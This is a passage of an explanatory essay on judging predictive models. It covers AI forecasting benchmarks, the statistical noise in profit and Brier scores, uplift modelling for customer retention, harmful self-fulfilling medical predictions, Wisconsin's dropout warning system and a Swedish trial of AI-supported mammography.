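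The exception was a set of 24 contracts on House districts, which attracted less than $250,000 in total. The FiveThirtyEight model scored 0.192 on them and Kalshi 0.241, and a trader who followed the model would have made money. This supports the idea that prices are easier to beat in a thinly traded market, though such a market also limits how much anyone can win.

Crane and Strumpf, who obtained their trading data from Kalshi, scored the forecasts every day for a month. They had many scores but only one presidential result. The markets had given Donald Trump a higher chance than the polls did, and he won. If Kamala Harris had won, the same forecasts would have ranked in the opposite order.

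### The case against judging forecasts by profit

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) argue in *Foresight Arena* that profit is the wrong way to measure forecasting because it also depends on when someone bets, how much they stake and how much risk they accept. In their benchmark, AI models submit probabilities for Polymarket questions without trading. Each model's result is the market's Brier score minus its own, so a model that copies the price gets zero.

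Someone who bets heavily on near-certain events can show a profit without any forecasting skill. For example, a contract that costs $0.97, pays $1 if it wins, and wins 97% of the time earns nothing on average. But someone who buys 20 unrelated contracts of this kind has a 54% chance of winning all of them, which would give them a profit and a perfect record.

Luck can hide real skill too. Suppose a bettor wins 52.5% of bets at even odds, which gives an average profit of 5% of the stake. Each $1 bet gains or loses $1, so its standard deviation is about $1, and the standard error of the average profit after n bets is 1/√n. For the expected profit to be 1.96 standard errors above zero, the usual test of significance, n has to be

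(1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,500

Even then, the bettor has only about a 50% chance of passing the test. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,100 bets. Returns per dollar are three times as variable for long shots priced at $0.10, so detecting the same profit margin takes nine times as many bets. By comparison, the World Cup agents placed 55 to 104 bets each, and Walsh and Joshi's comparison of calibration with accuracy covered one basketball season.

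But luck still affects how forecasts score against the price. In the equation for the Brier staking rule, profit and the score gap differ only by the divergence, which is the same whatever the outcome, so chance moves both by the same amount. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes 348 forecasts to detect a true advantage of 0.02 over the market's Brier score, and 1,392 to detect one of 0.01. They assume an 80% chance of detection, outcomes close to even, and forecasts that differ from the price by 15 percentage points. Under the same assumptions, a forecaster with the 0.02 advantage would need only about 77 bets to show a profit before costs. Profit is easier to detect here because a forecast can make money without scoring better than the price.

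Their own results show how hard it is to separate good models. After about 350 forecasts each, Claude Opus 4.5 led the market by 0.0049, GPT-5.2 by 0.0041 and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.0034, but none of these leads was statistically significant. Confirming a true lead of 0.005 would take more than 5,500 forecasts.

The objection about staking is stronger. Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) returned 39% under the Brier rule but would have returned 9% with equal stakes. Both figures come from the same forecasts, used in different ways, so a researcher who wants to know which model understands the world better should ignore both.

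The effect of timing is harder to remove. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov found that the models had their largest advantage on questions about cryptocurrency. The models forecast in the last ten minutes before the deadline, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest that they used news the price didn't yet reflect. If so, the score also measured how quickly the models used news.

A bettor still needs to measure profit, because fees and available prices can outweigh a small forecasting advantage. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite Prediction Arena, a test in which six language models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. The gap may come from fees, the choice of contracts or luck, and a trader can't tell which from forecast scores alone.

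## Predicting an outcome and changing it

When the payment company reviews a fraudulent payment, it always stops the fraud. Few actions are that reliable, and many work better on some people than on others. A discount may keep one customer who was about to leave but do nothing for another who has already signed with a competitor. It may drive away a third, who had forgotten about the subscription until the offer arrived. A model that predicts who will leave doesn't distinguish between these customers.

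Let p₀ be the chance of the outcome without the action, and p₁ the chance with it. The risk is p₀, and the effect of the action is p₀ − p₁. If preventing the outcome is worth V and acting costs k, acting pays on average when

(p₀ − p₁) × V > k

If a review always stops the fraud, p₁ is zero and the rule becomes p₀ > k/V, so the threshold is again a 5% risk of fraud. For other actions, the 5% threshold applies to how much the action reduces the risk, p₀ − p₁, rather than to the risk itself.

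Suppose a telephone company can send customers an offer that costs $10 whether or not they stay, and each customer is worth $200. It has two groups of 1,000 customers.

| Group | Risk without offer | Risk with offer | Customers kept | Payoff from 1,000 offers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk | 60% | 60% | 0 | −$10,000 |
| Low risk | 20% | 10% | 100 | +$10,000 |

A perfect risk model assigns the first group a risk of 60% and the second a risk of 20%. If the company has 1,000 offers to send and uses the model to target them, they all go to the first group, which ignores them. The model still scores well on most measures in the earlier sections. It is calibrated, its precision among the top 1,000 is 60%, and its AUC is 0.71. A model that ranked the low-risk group first would earn $20,000 more, even though its precision would be 20% and its AUC would be 0.29, which is worse than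 guessing.

Payoff measures that count every flagged leaver as saved, as e-Profits does, are also misleading. With a credit of $190 for each leaver and a charge of $10 for everyone else, such a measure values the high-risk list at $110,000 and the low-risk list at $30,000. Net benefit would rank the lists the same way. Expected maximum profit doesn't solve the problem, because it gives all leavers the same chance of accepting the offer.

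### Ascarza's retention experiments

In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) asked whether companies trying to keep customers should target those most likely to leave. Many studies had tried to identify these customers, but according to Ascarza, none had investigated whether they were the best ones to target.

The evidence comes from two field experiments described in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*. In one, a North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal letters. In the other, a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up their accounts. The experiments included more than 14,000 customers in total, according to *Research* (2021), a summary of the work for managers. Ascarza then used customers' past behaviour and other characteristics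 to estimate how strongly each would respond to the offer.

Targeting the most responsive customers lowered the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points compared with targeting those at the highest risk of leaving. In some cases, targeting the high-risk customers made more of them leave.

Neither company tried the two targeting rules side by side. The comparison was a simulation using data from the experiments, as Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*. Because customers were chosen at random to receive the offers, one can estimate what a rule would have achieved by taking the customers it would have picked and comparing those who got the offer with those who didn't. The result is therefore more credible than one from a simulation based on assumed responses, but it covers only two offers at two companies.

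Other experiments found that contacting customers can backfire. Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* reports an earlier randomised study by Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher of 65,000 mobile phone users in South America. Encouraging customers to switch to a plan that suited them better raised the share who left from 6% to 10%. Ascarza calls the message a "wake-up call" that alerted some people to how much they were spending. Customers were more likely to leave if their usage was falling or very variable, or if they often exceeded their allowance, and a risk model might well pick out such customers.

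*Segment Discovery* (2024) describes an online company that sent a random group of customers a message about its services. The message had almost no effect on customers with more than a 60% predicted chance of staying, and it tended to drive away those with a lower chance. The company would have done better to send no message than to send it to the customers judged most likely to leave.

### Estimating the effect on each customer

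An uplift model predicts the effect of an action on an outcome, rather than the outcome itself. *The foundations of cost-sensitive causal classification* (Verbeke, Olaya and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "causal classification" for choosing an action for each case according to its estimated effect.

An uplift model is harder to test than a risk model. A risk model's prediction for a customer can be compared with what that customer did, but an uplift model predicts the effect of an action on the customer, which nobody can observe. If a customer gets the offer and stays, the company can't find out whether that customer would have stayed anyway. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

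The company can, however, measure the offer's effect on groups. It gives the offer to a random half of its customers, the treatment group, and withholds it from the other half, the control group. Since chance alone decides who gets the offer, the two halves are alike on average, and the difference in how many stay estimates the offer's average effect. The same comparison works within any group the company could have defined before sending the offers.

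The Qini curve uses this to test a ranking. One ranks all customers by their predicted effect, takes the top share φ, and calculates

Qini(φ) = S_T(φ) − S_C(φ)

where S_T is the number of customers in that top share who got the offer and stayed, divided by the size of the whole treatment group. S_C is the same figure for the control group. The curve plots the result for every φ from zero to one.

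In the telephone example, suppose the treatment and control groups each contain 500 high-risk and 500 low-risk customers. If a model ranks the low-risk customers first, the top half of the list contains 450 who got the offer and stayed, and 400 who stayed without it. The curve reaches 450/1,000 − 400/1,000, or 5%, so the offer keeps 5 extra customers for every 100 in the whole customer base. The curve stays at 5% when the high-risk customers are added. If a model ranks the high-risk customers first, the curve is at zero halfway along the list and then rises to 5%.

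Unlike a curve that counts the leavers a model finds, a Qini curve can fall as the list gets longer, because an offer may drive people away. *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) describes a mobile phone company losing 9% of its customers a year. The rate rose to 10% when the company sent an offer to everybody, and fell to 7.8% when it used an uplift model to pick 30% of customers for the offer. If customers responded alike in both campaigns, the offer lowered the risk of leaving by 4 percentage points in the chosen group and raised it by about 3 points among everyone else.

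Researchers often condense the curve into the Qini coefficient, which divides the area between the curve and the line for a random ranking by the same area for a perfect model. Verbeke and colleagues criticise this definition of "perfect" because it assumes that everyone who got the offer and stayed would have left without it, and that everyone who stayed without the offer would have left if they had received it. No real campaign works like that, so a coefficient of 0.1 is hard to interpret.

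The curve also ignores the cost of the offer. To include it, Verbeke and colleagues combine the two halves of the experiment. For customers the model would target, they use the results of those who got the offer. For the rest, they use the results of those who didn't. In the telephone example, targeting the low-risk group gives

½ × 90% × $200 + ½ × 40% × $200 − ½ × $10 = $125

per customer, compared with $120 if nobody gets an offer. The gain is $5 for each of the 2,000 customers, or $10,000. Targeting the high-risk group gives $115, a loss of $10,000. These match the payoffs in the table, and calculating them required no knowledge of how any individual would have behaved otherwise.

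Uplift models often select far fewer people to contact. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) reports a policy that picked only 6.47% of an online service's customers and still improved retention significantly. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* also accounts for how much money each customer brings in, and ranks customers by the extra profit an offer would generate after its cost. In its two field experiments, this approach was significantly more profitable than competing methods.

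An estimated effect applies only to the action tested and the time of the test. A customer who ignores extra credit may accept a cheaper plan, or may accept the same credit a month later. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) therefore analyse many experiments together, covering nearly half a million customers, to separate customers' responsiveness from the effects of campaign design and timing.

### When risk is a good enough guide

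Estimating effects takes an experiment and a lot of data, while a risk model can often be trained on existing records. Targeting by risk is therefore reasonable if high-risk people also benefit most, and in some settings there is good reason to expect this. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks whatever a patient's risk. It lowers a 20% risk by 5 percentage points and a 4% risk by 1 point, so ranking patients by risk gives the same order as ranking them by effect. If the telephone company's offer persuaded a quarter of would-be leavers in every group to stay, the effect would be p₀/4, and the company should send the offer when p₀ is above 20%.

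The two rankings don't have to match exactly, as long as they lead the company to contact the same customers.

A risk model can even outperform an uplift model trained on too little data. Suppose the offer lowers the risk of leaving from 30% to 24% in one group of 1,000 customers and from 20% to 16% in another. The effects are 6 and 4 points, so 1,000 offers would earn $2,000 in the first group and lose $2,000 in the second. An experiment that sends the offer to half of each group estimates the difference between those effects with a standard error of about 3.7 points, so its estimates would rank the groups in the wrong order about 30% of the time. Records of who left in two groups of that size would almost always correctly show which group had the higher risk, and in this example that group also has the larger effect.

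But this works only because higher risk happened to go with a larger effect. Where high-risk people are the hardest to influence, as in the first telephone example, more data on risk would only make the company more confident in targeting the wrong people. A company that doesn't know which situation it is in can run a small experiment and compare the average effect at a few levels of risk, as *Segment Discovery* did. This needs much less data than estimating the effect for every type of customer, and it would show whether the high-risk group responds at all.

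### Models that change their own test data

Acting on a model's predictions changes the outcomes that would normally be used to check its accuracy. If the telephone company sends its offer to customers with a 20% risk of leaving, only 10% of them leave. The predicted risk then looks twice as high as it should be, although the prediction was correct and the offer worked.

Acting on an accurate prediction can also do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with incurable cancer. Because the side effects are unpleasant, the hospital decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they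 no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefit most.

The table adds invented numbers to their example, with 1,000 patients in each group. Before the change, everyone was treated.

| Tumour growth | Survived six months, before | Treated after the change? | Survived six months, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
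| Slow | 600 | Yes | 600 |
| Fast | 400 | No | 200 |

The new policy causes 200 more patients to die within six months. The model's AUC nevertheless rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the patients predicted to die sooner now do so even more often. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting. A hospital that used to treat either all patients or none now uses a model to divide them into two groups and treats only one group.

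| Who gets treated now | Earlier policy | If AUC rises, the change was | If AUC falls, the change was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk patients | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| High-risk patients | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Low-risk patients | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Low-risk patients | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

In the first row, for example, a treatment that works brings the high-risk patients' outcomes closer to everyone else's. The groups become harder to tell apart, so the model's AUC falls. A hospital might then withdraw the model even though it was helping patients. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful changes could raise AUC by more than 0.1, even without unusually large treatment effects.

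They also prove that if a model is calibrated both on the historical data and after the hospital starts using it, then for each group of patients, either the treatment stayed the same or changing it made no difference to the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That is right in this setting, though the model might still be useful for other purposes, such as telling patients what to expect.

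The theorem also suggests that checking calibration is a better way to detect harm than checking AUC. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. This 20-point gap equals the harm done by the new policy. In a real hospital, a gap could also come from a new drug or a change in which patients are referred. Van Amsterdam and colleagues make the same objection to all comparisons of outcomes before and after a model's introduction.

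Van Amsterdam and colleagues' results cover only two groups and an earlier policy that treated everyone alike. Their radiotherapy example is hypothetical, but some doctors do use risk scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid giving aggressive treatment to patients with a poor outlook, because they expect it to be futile. The researchers also point out that guidance from US and European drug regulators on monitoring medical AI focused on predictive performance, which doesn't protect patients against this kind of failure.

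### School dropout in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, the US state of Wisconsin gave its schools a prediction of whether each pupil aged about 10 to 14 would finish high school on time. Its Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts about each pupil to label them as low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using records of about 215,000 pupils.

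The predictions were fairly accurate. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. The predicted chances of graduating were too low, but pupils with higher scores generally graduated more often (AUC 0.80).

The ranking was less fair between groups. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80%, the system scored White pupils at about 35% and non-White pupils at about 60%. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have helped these White pupils before the non-White pupils, although both groups needed help equally.

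Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the labels improved graduation. The state labelled a pupil high-risk if the predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 3 percentage points, was below 78.5%. Pupils just below and just above this cutoff are almost identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff is an estimate of the label's effect.

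| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

The high-risk label may therefore have helped a lot or not at all. About 11% of the state's roughly 65,000 pupils in each year group got this label. If it raised each pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, about 350 more would graduate every year. But even if the true effect near the cutoff were that large, a study this imprecise would have only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant result. The estimate also doesn't cover pupils at much higher risk, who may be harder to help. And if counsellors' time is limited, some of the difference could come from giving less attention to pupils just above the cutoff.

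One possible reason for a small effect is that the system left schools to decide how to act. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. Even a perfect list of future dropouts would be of little use to a school that had no effective help to offer those students.

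Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual predictions. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts, and facts about schools and districts predict dropout almost as well as the full set of data. The researchers argue that directing help to struggling schools would raise graduation by at least as much as using the individual scores. They assume that an intervention works equally well on every pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. Their conclusion could be wrong if, for example, tutoring helps pupils at moderate risk far more than those who have stopped attending. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school-level predictions were also "much more actionable", since a state can send money or training to a school.

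Earlier trials elsewhere in the United States had randomly assigned schools to use early-warning systems. In one, with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, schools with a system had slightly less chronic absence after a year but no improvement in suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Both trials were too short to measure graduation.

### Trials of deployed models

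A randomised trial measures the effect of a model on outcomes directly. Some doctors or schools, chosen at random, get the model, and the others work without it. The difference between the two groups' results reflects everything that happens between a prediction and a payoff, such as whether doctors read the prediction, what they do about it and how well that works. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising caregivers rather than patients. A doctor who uses a model for some patients may start to treat the others differently too, which would make the comparison less reliable.

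The largest trial of AI in breast cancer screening randomly assigned women to one of two ways of having their X-rays read. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on 105,934 women in Sweden who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. For half, two radiologists read each X-ray in the usual way. For the other half, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read it, and also marked suspicious areas.

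| Result | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first two rows measure detection, and AI was better on the first and no worse on the second. The third row is closer to what matters to patients, because cancers that appear between screenings include those the screening missed. There were 12% fewer of these between-screening cancers with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. The trial aimed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it succeeded.

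ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The trial doesn't establish that.

Based on the percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while about 82 and 93 appeared between screenings. So AI support found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other 65 or so would presumably have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner may have helped the patients. Others might never have caused harm. The share of cancers found at screening rises in both cases, so it can't show whether an extra diagnosis was helpful or unnecessary.

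The clearest benefit so far may be the time saved. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% in earlier results from the same trial. This helps a screening programme with too few radiologists even if patients' outcomes stay the same. Kristina Lång, one of the researchers, said in Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported mammography detected more cancers during screening* that studies of later screening rounds and of cost-effectiveness were still needed to understand the long-term benefits and risks.

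Trials of rare outcomes have to be very large. If AI reduces cancers found between screenings by 12%, a trial with an 80% chance of confirming it would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as in each group of the Swedish trial. Trials also take years, and models change in the meantime. The Swedish trial tested Transpara version 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*). Its main results appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined, and they may not apply to a later version or to a country with fewer experienced radiologists.

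Some patients may also be harmed even when the average result is good, and a disappointing result doesn't show what went wrong. If a school trial finds no effect, the predictions may have been poor, the teachers may have ignored them, or the tutoring may not have worked. Measures of accuracy help to rule out the first explanation.

Companies can run trials much more cheaply, because their outcomes are common and appear within weeks. Suppose the telephone company sends its offer to all but a random 100 of the 1,000 customers in the responsive group. Each offer earns $10 on average, so withholding 100 of them costs $1,000. The company can also use the customers without an offer to measure the risk when nobody acts, and to retrain its model on data that the offers haven't changed. The estimated effect would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the company would need to repeat the trial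 several times to be confident that the offer lowers the risk by more than the 5 points at which it breaks even.
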